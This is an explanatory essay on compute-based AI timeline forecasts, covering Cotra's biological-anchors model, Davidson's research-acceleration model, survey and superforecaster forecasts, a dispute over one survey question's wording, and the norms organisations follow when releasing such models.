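# Publishing detailed compute-based models of AI timelines: practice and norms

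## What a compute-based timeline model is, and what it means to publish one

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level, usually transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect TAI early have "short" timelines, and those who expect it late have "long" ones. These labels are relative, and their meaning changes over time. A median of 2040 looked early in 2020, but by 2026 many forecasters would call it late.

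Many researchers, company heads and forecasters have stated such a date, or a probability that TAI will arrive by some year, but few have shown how they got it. A bare forecast is one published without the model or reasoning behind it. Some authors leave the reasoning out on purpose because they regard it as an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. Readers can ignore a bare forecast or defer to it, which means adopting the estimate because of who made it, without checking the reasons.

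Funding and policy decisions depend on these dates. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model is the best known in the field, explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan how timelines would affect the work of her then employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She said it mattered most whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If it did, the foundation would put more into AI risk and could direct grants at institutions and system designs it could already identify. If the plausible window was 40 to 80 years away, she would expect the foundation to talk much less about AI in particular and to favour slow investments such as work with high-school students. A legislature deciding whether a rule can wait a few years faces a similar choice.

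### Three inputs and a toy example

A compute-based timeline model forecasts that transformative AI (TAI) will arrive in the first year when a developer can afford the compute needed to train it. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, used to train or run an AI system. The model needs three inputs: the compute that training TAI would require with the algorithms of some starting year, the rate at which better algorithms lower that requirement, and the compute a developer can afford each year. Affordable compute is the money a developer will spend on a training run multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar buys. Because these quantities are so large, forecasters count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

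The numbers in this toy example are chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose that training TAI in 2020 would take 10³¹ FLOP, and that better algorithms halve this requirement every three years. Suppose also that the richest developer can afford 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020, and that this amount triples every year. The gap in 2020 is seven OOMs. Tripling adds 0.48 OOM a year to what the developer can afford, and better algorithms cut the requirement by 0.10 OOM a year, so the gap shrinks by about 0.58 OOM a year. Closing it therefore takes about twelve years (7 ÷ 0.58), which puts TAI around 2032.

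If affordable compute doubles every year instead of tripling, the gap closes at 0.40 OOM a year and the date moves to about 2037. If compute still triples but the requirement rises to 10³⁴ FLOP, the gap is ten OOMs and closes at 0.58 OOM a year, which also gives a date of about 2037.

Two forecasters can therefore both publish "2037" while making quite different assumptions, and readers who see only the date can't tell which assumptions each one made. Between 2020 and 2026, affordable compute grows 64-fold if it doubles yearly and 729-fold if it triples, and anyone with good data on AI companies' spending could check which happened. If the data showed tripling, the forecaster who had assumed doubling should move to about 2032, but the one who had assumed a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP would have no reason to move.

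A model can produce a usable date even when the compute requirement is very uncertain. At the toy example's growth rates, each extra OOM of required compute delays TAI by only 1.7 years. Cotra told Filan that her estimate of the requirement spans about 22 OOMs, which at those rates is a spread of about 38 years.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra defined TAI more precisely than the comparison with the industrial revolution does, as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of roughly every 25. Her proxy for its arrival was the year in which a developer could afford to train one model that would have this effect if many copies of it ran everywhere. She expected this proxy to err in both directions, because several specialised systems might transform the economy sooner, and a shortage of training data or suitable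 training environments might delay TAI after the compute became affordable.

Cotra based her estimate of the compute required on biology, starting with the brain, hence the name biological anchors. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which fires about once a second, so if one firing counts as roughly one FLOP, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) recounts that Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had investigated this figure separately and arrived at a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra then set her transformative model at ten times the brain's compute because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (her example is cameras and eyes), though a transformative model could also get by with somewhat less than a person's full range of abilities.

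Training such a model takes far more compute than running it. How much more depends on what counts as one piece of training data, meaning how long the model runs before it gets feedback. A language model gets feedback after every word. A system learning the video game StarCraft waits perhaps ten minutes for feedback on whether it has won. In evolution, the feedback is whether an animal reproduces, which may take years. Cotra calls this wait the effective horizon length. Making the wait ten times longer multiplies the training compute by ten, so she split the calculation into short, medium and long horizons.

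For the lifetime anchor, Cotra estimated how much computation one brain does while a child grows into an adult, about 10²⁴ FLOP, then revised the figure well upwards because machine learning systems have always needed more experience than people to learn a task. For the evolution anchor, she estimated the computation done by all animals with neurons over about a billion years, treating the average animal as a nematode worm. The genome anchor is based on a model that does as much computation as a brain but has only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), an illustrated guide to Cotra's model, and the weight she put on each anchor.

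| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
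| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. (The weights are those in Astral Codex Ten's account; Epoch AI has the short-horizon and long-horizon figures the other way round.)

Cotra described the weighting as the most subjective part of the exercise, and it drew most of the criticism. She began with equal weights on all six anchors, then tried equal weights on the three neural network anchors alone. The median moved little in either case, but the chance of TAI within five or ten years moved much more. She gave less weight to the lifetime and genome anchors because they would require a real break from how machine learning works. She also gave less weight to any path on which TAI would already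 be cheap. She reasoned that if a million dollars had been enough in 2020, somebody would have done it, but she could not say whether anyone would have at 30 billion dollars.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost about ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. She assumed that the largest training budget would reach a billion dollars in 2025, then double every two years up to a ceiling of 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit. Epoch AI lists the model's result as an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, with a median of 2052.

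### Davidson's addition: AI that speeds up AI research

In Cotra's model, algorithms and hardware improve at rates she set in advance. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also working for Open Philanthropy, published a model in which those rates depend on research effort. He used a family of growth models from economics in which more research brings more progress, but each further step takes more research than the last. He also counted AI systems as part of the research workforce.

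The calculation also needs the gap in compute between AI that can do some cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's median requirement for AI that could readily do all of them was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value, would need 10,000 times less. He interpolated between these points. As affordable compute grows from the lower requirement to the higher one, AI does more of the work of designing chips and algorithms, which speeds up progress and lets AI do still more of that work. His rough guess was that automating 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up by a factor of 1.3, and that automating 40 percent would speed it up by a factor of 1.8. Investors also put in more money as they see what the systems can earn.

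Counterintuitively, if the final requirement stays fixed, a wider gap between partial and full automation brings full automation sooner, because AI systems that can usefully do research arrive earlier. Davidson acknowledged that he did not model the cost of data, and that he assumed investment would rise once investors took notice rather than deriving the rise from firms' expected profits. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) estimates that, on net, his changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

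### Degrees of disclosure

Publishing a timeline can mean anything from naming a year to posting a program. A single date such as "2052" is the least a forecaster can offer. A distribution also shows how sure the forecaster is. For someone who must prepare for an early arrival, Cotra's 10 percent chance by 2031 is more useful than her median.

A forecast can also come with a written rationale. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raises one researcher's probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15 percent to just under 30 percent. It attributes the change to faster progress in some areas, above all on software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check. Readers can dispute these reasons, but they cannot work out from prose alone how far the probability should fall if one of them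 is wrong.

To publish a compute-based timeline model in detail, a forecaster has to release its parameter values and ideally working code. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that announced her model, linked to the full report and a Python program, and let readers see other people's forecasts for various parameters. She did ask readers not to spread key graphics widely.

Other people then changed the inputs in the spreadsheet Cotra had released. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn shortened the halving time for algorithms to between 1.3 and 1.6 years, assumed a transformative model would run on slightly less compute than the brain instead of ten times as much, and moved some weight towards the lifetime anchor. His median was 2036, or 2032 with more aggressive values. Astral Codex Ten cut the spending ceiling to 0.1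 percent of GDP, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in compute prices, sped up algorithmic progress and changed the weights, which moved the median to about 2065. Anyone can see which inputs produce the gap of almost thirty years between 2036 and 2065, and look for evidence on them. In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with later measurements from Epoch AI and, according to Astral Codex Ten, got 2030, mostly because algorithms had improved by about 200 percent a year, where Cotra and Davidson had assumed about 30 percent.

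Publishing code does not replace explaining the rationale. Cotra's program contains her weights as six numbers, but not the reasoning about what a million dollars would have bought. A model's output can also differ from what its author believes. Forecasters distinguish an inside view, which is what a person's own reasoning implies, from an all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to other people's opinions. Even the inside view can differ from the model, since it may include considerations the model omits. Cotra told Filan that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's. Hobbhahn published a separate "independent impression" with a median of 2041, to allow for wars, pandemics and other things the model leaves out, and in December 2023 he added a note that his median was now 2030 or earlier. By 2022 Cotra's own median had moved to 2040, although the model still gives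 2052 with her 2020 settings.

### A recent model, and what a compute slowdown does to it

Later modellers can use a measure that did not exist in 2020, the time horizon reported by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. (Cotra's effective horizon length is a different measure, which concerns feedback during training.) METR found that the time horizon on software tasks at 50 percent success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, built METR's measurements into its own model and intends to revise its forecasts regularly.

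What happens to that trend if compute stops growing so fast? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published a short model that answers the question. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They further assume that algorithms improve through experiments, that experiments consume compute, and that new ideas may get harder to find. After a while the growth of algorithmic efficiency then settles at a fixed multiple of the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a developer's total research compute, the result is

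growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here ε is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1 percent more training compute with the algorithms held fixed, and λ/β is the multiple that links experimental compute to algorithms. Time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the paper infers that ε is constant. If so, halving compute growth halves time horizon growth.

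The paper tests whether ε is constant on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in compute but share their algorithms. A single slope accounts for about 91 percent of the variation across 30 data points, and about 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each developer divided compute between model size and data. The paper does not treat this result as decisive, because it covers only two families and the curve shows some sign of flattening at the top.

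The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, reported by the news outlet The Information, in which compute grows at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the forecast, this slowdown delays AI that completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delays grow, and AI that completes one-week tasks half the time arrives seven years late instead of two.

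These results rest on an openly stated assumption that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. That rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research improve algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. With human researchers added to the equation, halving compute growth still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent. This check does not cover AI labour that multiplies quickly, which is central to Davidson's model. A reader who has both models can see that they differ on how much extra research labour speeds up algorithmic progress when compute is scarce, and that evidence on this question would decide between them.

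Whitfill and colleagues also released a web application in which anyone can enter a path for compute, in FLOP or dollars, and see the resulting path for the time horizon. Users in 2026 have reason to question its starting slope. METR put the 50 percent time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, while the 2019 to 2025 trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026. METR's estimate is rough, because it has few tasks of that length and has often had to guess how long they would take a person. Astral Codex Ten dates a bend in the trend to around 2024, when developers began having models use more compute on each answer. The compute series in Whitfill and colleagues' model covers training and experiments but not this use. If growth in the time horizon has sped up while growth in research compute has not, the two are no longer proportional, and the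 model's calculated delay would need to be updated.

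## Why most forecasts are published as a probability without a model

Most published AI timelines are someone's judgement, without a model that a reader could rerun. In a January 2023 review, Epoch AI sorted ten well-known forecasts into five that came from an explicit model, such as Cotra's, and five that were judgements: a survey of AI researchers, the forecasting platform Metaculus, the forecasting team Samotsvety, Cotra's own updated view, and that of her colleague Holden Karnofsky. The even split makes models look more common than they are, because Epoch AI left out forecasts that came with little explanation. One of those was by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later built a model with the AI Futures Project.

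### What surveys, platforms and companies release

Surveys of AI researchers mostly yield median dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey in which the median date for even odds that machines outperform humans at every task was 2047. (Language models drafted most of this review for the think tank RAND, and its human authors checked and revised it.) The same survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of the 69-year gap may be the time it takes to put capable systems to work across the economy. Readers can't tell from the dates alone how much of the gap comes from that delay and how much from the wording of the questions.

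The Forecasting Research Institute collects far more reasoning. Since June 2025 it has put monthly questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has 339 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry staff. It also asks 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the first three rounds produced 1.7 million words of written explanation. In a later round, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute asked about AI speeding up AI research, the central mechanism in Davidson's model. But it reports the answers side by side, without equations that link them.

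Without a model linking two forecasts, a reader can't calculate how far an early result for one should move the other. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a survey round held in April and May 2026. The median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80 percent success to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The same panel's median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, was 2050. Because no model connects the two medians, the reader has to guess how far METR's measurement should move the AGI date.

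Metaculus combines the forecasts of everyone who answers a question. Its median date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, as Sarma and colleagues report, though its criteria for AGI are easier to meet than those in many definitions. Metaculus publishes those criteria and the combined distribution, but it has no model to release because the forecast comes from hundreds of people with different reasons for their answers.

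Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong track records, estimated in January 2023 that the chance of AGI was 31 percent by 2030, 63 percent by 2050 and 81 percent by 2100. These figures did not give a full distribution, so to compare them with other forecasts, Epoch AI fitted a curve to each member's answers and combined the curves. This gave 28, 60 and 89 percent, raising the figure for 2100 by eight points.

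Company leaders often give a date and a sentence or two of explanation. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted models that perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Sarma and colleagues add that he has described the mechanism, a loop in which systems good at coding and research help build their successors. This explanation includes no rates, so it could equally support a date five years later. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, but a target doesn't show how likely the company thinks it is to succeed.

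The Forecasting Research Institute compared its panel's answers with such statements and found Amodei's hard to use. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Amodei's forecast of Nobel-level systems by 2026 or 2027 might imply a much earlier date, but the institute judged its implications "somewhat unclear".

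### Reasons other than secrecy

Some forecasters withhold their reasoning because they fear it would speed up AI development. Most forecasts without a model probably have more ordinary explanations, though there is little evidence for some of these.

Lack of time is the best documented reason for publishing a probability without a model. When Samotsvety released a set of AI forecasts in 2022, it told readers that its members had no time to write up their rationales. A model takes much more work than a rationale. Judging by its contents, a model like Cotra's very likely takes months to build.

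Scoring rules give forecasters little reason to spend months building a model. Under the Brier score, a common rule, the penalty for a forecast is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 20 percent to an event that doesn't happen receives a penalty of 0.04, whether the 20 percent came from a spreadsheet or a minute's thought. A forecast about 2050 also can't be scored until 2050. The effect of scoring rules on what forecasters write is an inference.

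In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to change the incentive with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks. According to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the tournament rewarded rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This produced more explanation but no models. Each team wrote up its main arguments in many pages of prose.

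Some judgement is also hard to write down as a formula. Karnofsky, for example, published the inputs to his forecast of the chance of transformative AI by 2100, but weighed them in his head. The inputs were about 70 percent from expert opinion, 80 percent from Cotra's model and 20 percent from a model that treats the years of AI research so far as failed trials. A plain average would be about 57 percent. Karnofsky settled on about two-thirds, so he either trusted the lowest figure less than the others or took something else into account.

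Epoch AI suspected that this sort of unwritten reasoning is widespread. Its weighted average of the five judgements gave a 57 percent chance of transformative or general AI by 2050, against 27 percent for the five models, and it concluded that people were drawing on a lot of information that the models left out. The gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the model average gave substantial weight to models built on long-run historical frequencies, which put the chance by 2050 at around 10 percent. Cotra's model alone gave 47 percent, so a forecaster who simply preferred her approach would be most of the way from 27 to 57 percent without any tacit knowledge. Epoch AI itself thought that such a preference explained much of the difference.

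Some forecasters say they defer to others. One XPT team named Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community, and argued that without strong counterarguments "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to them. Suppose a forecaster's own reasoning implies 10 percent, Cotra's figure is 50 percent, and the forecaster gives each equal weight. The forecaster then publishes 30 percent, a number that doesn't come from any model. Readers who average this forecast with Cotra's count her estimate twice. How much deference changed the tournament's results is unknown, but the superforecasters can't have deferred very much, because they gave AGI by 2030 a 1 percent chance when Metaculus's median for a weak form of AGI was 2028.

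A detailed model also gives critics more to dispute. Cotra published her weights and her spreadsheet, and other people used them to argue that her median was more than a decade too late or too early. Critics can't do this to a forecaster who gives only a date, such as 2040. It would be natural for forecasters to withhold their models for this reason, but this is an inference, because people rarely state such a motive in print.

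Company staff also face confidentiality constraints, because a model of their company's own progress would need information about its compute budget and unpublished algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues had to take OpenAI's spending projection from a news report. Sarma and colleagues expect that AI companies may hesitate to share measurements of how much AI already speeds up their research, because of competition and how regulators and the public might interpret them. This assessment of the companies' incentives doesn't establish that Amodei or anyone else has an unpublished model and would publish it if allowed.

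### Superforecasters' answers in Cotra's model

The XPT allows an unusual comparison, because its superforecasters both gave direct probabilities and answered questions about some of the inputs to Cotra's model.

The direct question was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent AI, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. About 30 superforecasters answered it, and a similar number forecast the price of compute, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of algorithms. The institute put these compute and algorithm forecasts into Cotra's model, kept her estimate of the compute that transformative AI requires, and calculated the chance that that much compute would be attainable.

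| Forecast or calculation | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model: compute for TAI attainable | about 3% | about 20% | 61% |
| Cotra's own inputs: compute for TAI attainable | 8% | 47% | 78% |

The first two rows measure different things. AGI may be harder to reach than transformative AI, since machines could transform the economy while people still do part of the work. Having enough compute to build a system is also different from having built it, as Cotra acknowledged. She expected her model to give too high a chance of transformative AI in the first few years and too low a chance after about fifty years. The two rows fit that pattern, since the model's probability is higher than the other row's in 2030, equal in 2050 and lower in 2100, but with only three dates and two different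 definitions, this could be chance.

The second row combines the superforecasters' growth rates with Cotra's estimate of how much compute is enough, so the match in 2050 is not a sign that they hold something like her model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* points out that the tournament had no question on the compute requirement, and *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* calls that requirement a very important driver of the output. A superforecaster who privately thought a thousandth of Cotra's figure would be enough should expect affordable compute much sooner than the calculation implies.

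The XPT forecasters' growth rates could also be used in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which derives the compute requirement from scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance, rather than from biology. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the forecasters' rates with that model's inputs. With Epoch AI's default inputs, the model's median is 2036.

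A survey after the tournament makes the match look more fragile still. It asked 78 superforecasters for the chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070, one way of defining transformative AI. Their median was 3.8 percent. For the same year, the calculation with superforecasters' inputs gives about 35 percent that the compute is attainable. Somebody who accepts both figures must think either that Cotra's requirement is far too low or that enough compute would seldom lead to such growth. These are very different beliefs, and the superforecasters' numbers can't tell them apart. (The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and more people answered it than had forecast the inputs, so some of the gap may come from that.)

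The comparison shows more clearly why the superforecasters' inputs give later dates than Cotra's. Since the requirement is the same in the last two rows, the three inputs account for the whole drop from 47 to 20 percent by 2050. The superforecasters expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years, while Cotra had assumed 2.5. They expected the most expensive training run up to 2025 to cost 35 million dollars, while she had assumed a billion. Anyone can check such figures within a few years, whereas the 20.5 percent for 2050 can't be tested for decades. By 2025, training compute had already grown enough to falsify some of the superforecasters' predictions.

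### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

A probability published without a model still needs a clear statement of the event it refers to. In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert on its panel saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the state of AI, not how likely each scenario was.

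Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the best match among three scenarios may still match poorly, and that the announcement should at least have said so. Bouchard also pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who thinks 30 percent of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer "30" whether they are 51 percent or 99 percent sure of it.

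The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the readings can be. Let p be the chance a forecaster gives to rapid progress, a the chance that the panel will call it rapid if it is, and b the chance that the panel will call it rapid if it isn't. The chance that the panel's verdict is "rapid" is then

p × a + (1 − p) × b

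With p at 23 percent, a at 90 percent and b at 20 percent, the result is 36 percent. If a and b stand for shares of the panel, the same formula gives the expected share of votes. That share was the best answer under the survey's scoring rule, which penalised squared errors. A panellist with the same a and b who answered "23" would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4 percent chance. The answer equals the belief for every value of p only if the panel is sure to vote unanimously and correctly.

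The institute's staff quickly accepted the first objection but at first defended the second practice. They wanted a question they could score by counting votes, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking about the panel separates a stubborn panellist's private opinion from what the group will conclude. A commenter on titotal's post argued that people often answer more truthfully when the question is about others. These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't justify reporting the answers as the chance of rapid progress. titotal suggested asking for that chance directly as well. Karger said the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that one question out of 18 did not undermine the rest.

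By early December the institute had reworded both the report and the announcement to state that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The critics could find the mistake because the institute had published the full text of its questions, whereas a company leader who names a year in an interview provides no such text to check.

Summaries of later rounds have had similar problems. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complains that the Forecasting Research Institute's blog post about its February 2026 results left out the nuance in the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in how they compare with AI. In the spring 2026 round, the institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year if they do.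 The median answers were 80 percent and 2050, which imply roughly a 40 percent chance of such a majority by 2050. The institute's heading for this result left out the condition that a majority agrees before 2100, and gave 2050 as the median date for AGI itself.

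## The written and unwritten rules on releasing timeline models

Anyone who builds a timeline model has to decide when to release it, to whom and with what warnings. No field-wide written rule appears to cover that decision, and the general guidance on publishing AI research deals with other things. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues advise AI labs on how widely to share their findings, methods and models, but by "models" they mean trained AI systems, not forecasts. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, which is also about AI research, discusses how nuclear weapons data is treated as secret from the moment it is created, and argues against simply restricting publication.

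No common rule governs the release of timeline models. One author asked her readers for restraint, a few organisations wrote procedures for their own staff, and AI companies keep internal figures confidential. People worried about AI risk often expect each other to be careful, but haven't written down what that involves. These rules vary a lot in how strongly they can be enforced. An employer can hold back a report or dismiss someone for leaking it, but a community can only disapprove, and an author who has already posted a model can only ask readers to be careful with it.

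One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that vague norms on information hazards kept work unpublished, because people who are unsure what to do tend to be cautious. The commenter suggested explicit rules, such as asking at least five peers from different organisations before publishing on certain topics. Nobody seems to have adopted this for timeline models.

### Cotra's request to her readers

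When Cotra announced her *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020, she put the full text in an online folder that anyone could open, and asked for feedback. She added that she would "prefer" people not to share it widely "in a low-bandwidth way", such as by posting key graphics on Facebook or Twitter, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and the report might contain errors. She had written most of it before July, had not fully incorporated later comments, and had not settled many of the inputs.

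Cotra was worried that some of her numbers might be wrong, and that readers might mistake one employee's draft for the position of a large funder. Neither concern is about an information hazard. Her request left people free to discuss the model at any length. It concerned the circulation of a single chart without the code and caveats, which reduces the model to a bare forecast. Someone who feared hype about AI might have made the same request, since a chart spreads more widely than a full report, but Cotra did not give that reason.

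She could not enforce the request and did not claim she could. Both reasons for it would no longer apply once reviewers had checked the report and Open Philanthropy had decided what it thought of the conclusions.

### Open Philanthropy's review before release

Open Philanthropy usually had its long reports checked before publishing them. Someone who had watched the team at work later recalled in a forum discussion that such investigations generally took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert review. The reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's report on the risk from power-seeking AI included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group much more pessimistic about AI than Open Philanthropy was.

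Davidson's model went through the same process. By December 2021 he had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet. He then spent a year adding features, collecting and answering comments, and testing how far the results depended on particular assumptions. According to a person who worked on the model's engineering, the report was essentially final well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Davidson published it in January 2023. (People still dispute whether Open Philanthropy also had strategic reasons for its caution.)

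This kind of review is a formal rule that the employer can enforce, because it decides when the report comes out. The review is meant to improve quality, but the delay is a particular problem for a compute-based model. In the toy example above, affordable compute triples in a year, so a model that spends a year in review has outdated starting values when it is published. Outsiders also can't correct it until then.

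Cotra released her draft with a warning attached, so readers could use her model at once. An external review by Jennifer Lin reached the Effective Altruism Forum only in November 2022, more than two years later. By then, Hobbhahn and Astral Codex Ten had published their own versions with different inputs. When a model is valuable mainly because other people can change its assumptions, releasing it early with a warning seems better than waiting for review, provided that readers respect the warning.

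### Epoch AI's objection procedure

Epoch AI came closest to a written policy on releasing forecasts. When it introduced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, a reader pointed out that *The Economist* had shown its work under the heading "The blessings of scale". The reader asked how the group decided what to analyse and how to present it, since research that informs people about transformative AI might also excite them about building larger models. Epoch AI replied with its current procedure:

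1. Staff announce that they intend to publish a paper or blog post, and any staff member may object.
2. The staff discuss the objection. If they conclude that publication would do harm and that the harm outweighs the benefits, they don't publish.
3. If they can't reach a consensus, they discuss the matter with some trusted partners and ask for advice.
4. They share some of the unpublished work privately, case by case.

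A single objection therefore starts a discussion but does not block a release. The procedure leaves open what counts as harm, who the trusted partners are, and who decides if the staff still disagree after hearing the partners' advice.

Asked how often staff had objected and with what result, one staff member recalled three in-depth conversations about particular publications, none of which led to a substantive change. But the same person could think of at least three cases in which the team had dropped a project, or cut information from an article, to avoid drawing attention to a topic.

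By this count, the formal procedure had changed nothing of substance. The effect came earlier, when authors guessed what might cause trouble and picked another project or a less conspicuous way of presenting the result. An outsider who looked only at formal objections would miss it. The count is rough, since it comes from one person's memory and combines dropped projects with edited articles. It also does not show whether a timeline model was among them.

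One forum user strongly downvoted the question, making it less prominent, and explained that the aim was to discourage further conversation on the subject. The user also thought it bad policy to ask organisations whether they have secret projects, because one that does might have to lie. Shortly afterwards the same person decided that this was overthinking and withdrew the downvotes. The worry about forcing people to lie is reasonable, but Epoch AI had just shown that an organisation can say how many projects it has without naming them. Such a count helps readers, who otherwise can't tell whether a group has published all its findings or only those it was comfortable sharing.

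Epoch AI has since described its approach differently. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director Jaime Sevilla wrote that the organisation shares most of its work publicly, including with AI developers. The exceptions he listed were mostly work for clients, such as private reports and advice to governments on sensitive topics. He acknowledged that staff disagree about whether advancing AI will benefit society, and called the organisation "decidedly neutral" on the question. He said it would continue projects that speed up or slow down AI as long as their main purpose was public understanding.

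Sevilla neither mentioned the 2022 procedure nor withdrew it, so staff may still be using it. But it would be harder to use for its original purpose, because an objection that a paper will speed up AI can only succeed if the staff agree that speeding up AI is harmful, and the organisation now takes no position on that.

In a forum discussion, speaking for himself, Sevilla said that Epoch AI was willing to publish work that plausibly speeds up AI development, and gave its FrontierMath benchmark and a paper on distributed training as examples. He also said that management had chosen not to talk publicly about the risks of AI because its members disagreed about them, the subject would alienate people sceptical of such risks, and they were not comfortable writing about it with the evidence they had. Open Philanthropy, a major funder, could suggest topics but had no editorial control, and Sevilla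 said he had turned down some of its suggestions.

### Secrecy rules for research results

MIRI and the company Conjecture adopted stricter rules than Epoch AI's, but they wrote them for technical research. MIRI's came first. Nate Soares announced in *2018 update* (2018) that most of the institute's results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that this default applied to its research overall.

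MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend. Soares worried that nobody could predict what else such insights would make possible. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which computes with upper and lower bounds to guarantee a limit on the error but doesn't make calculations faster. MIRI could safely publish those. Others might resemble probability theory, which can't classify pictures by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Since it might take years to find out which kind an insight was, he favoured delaying publication.

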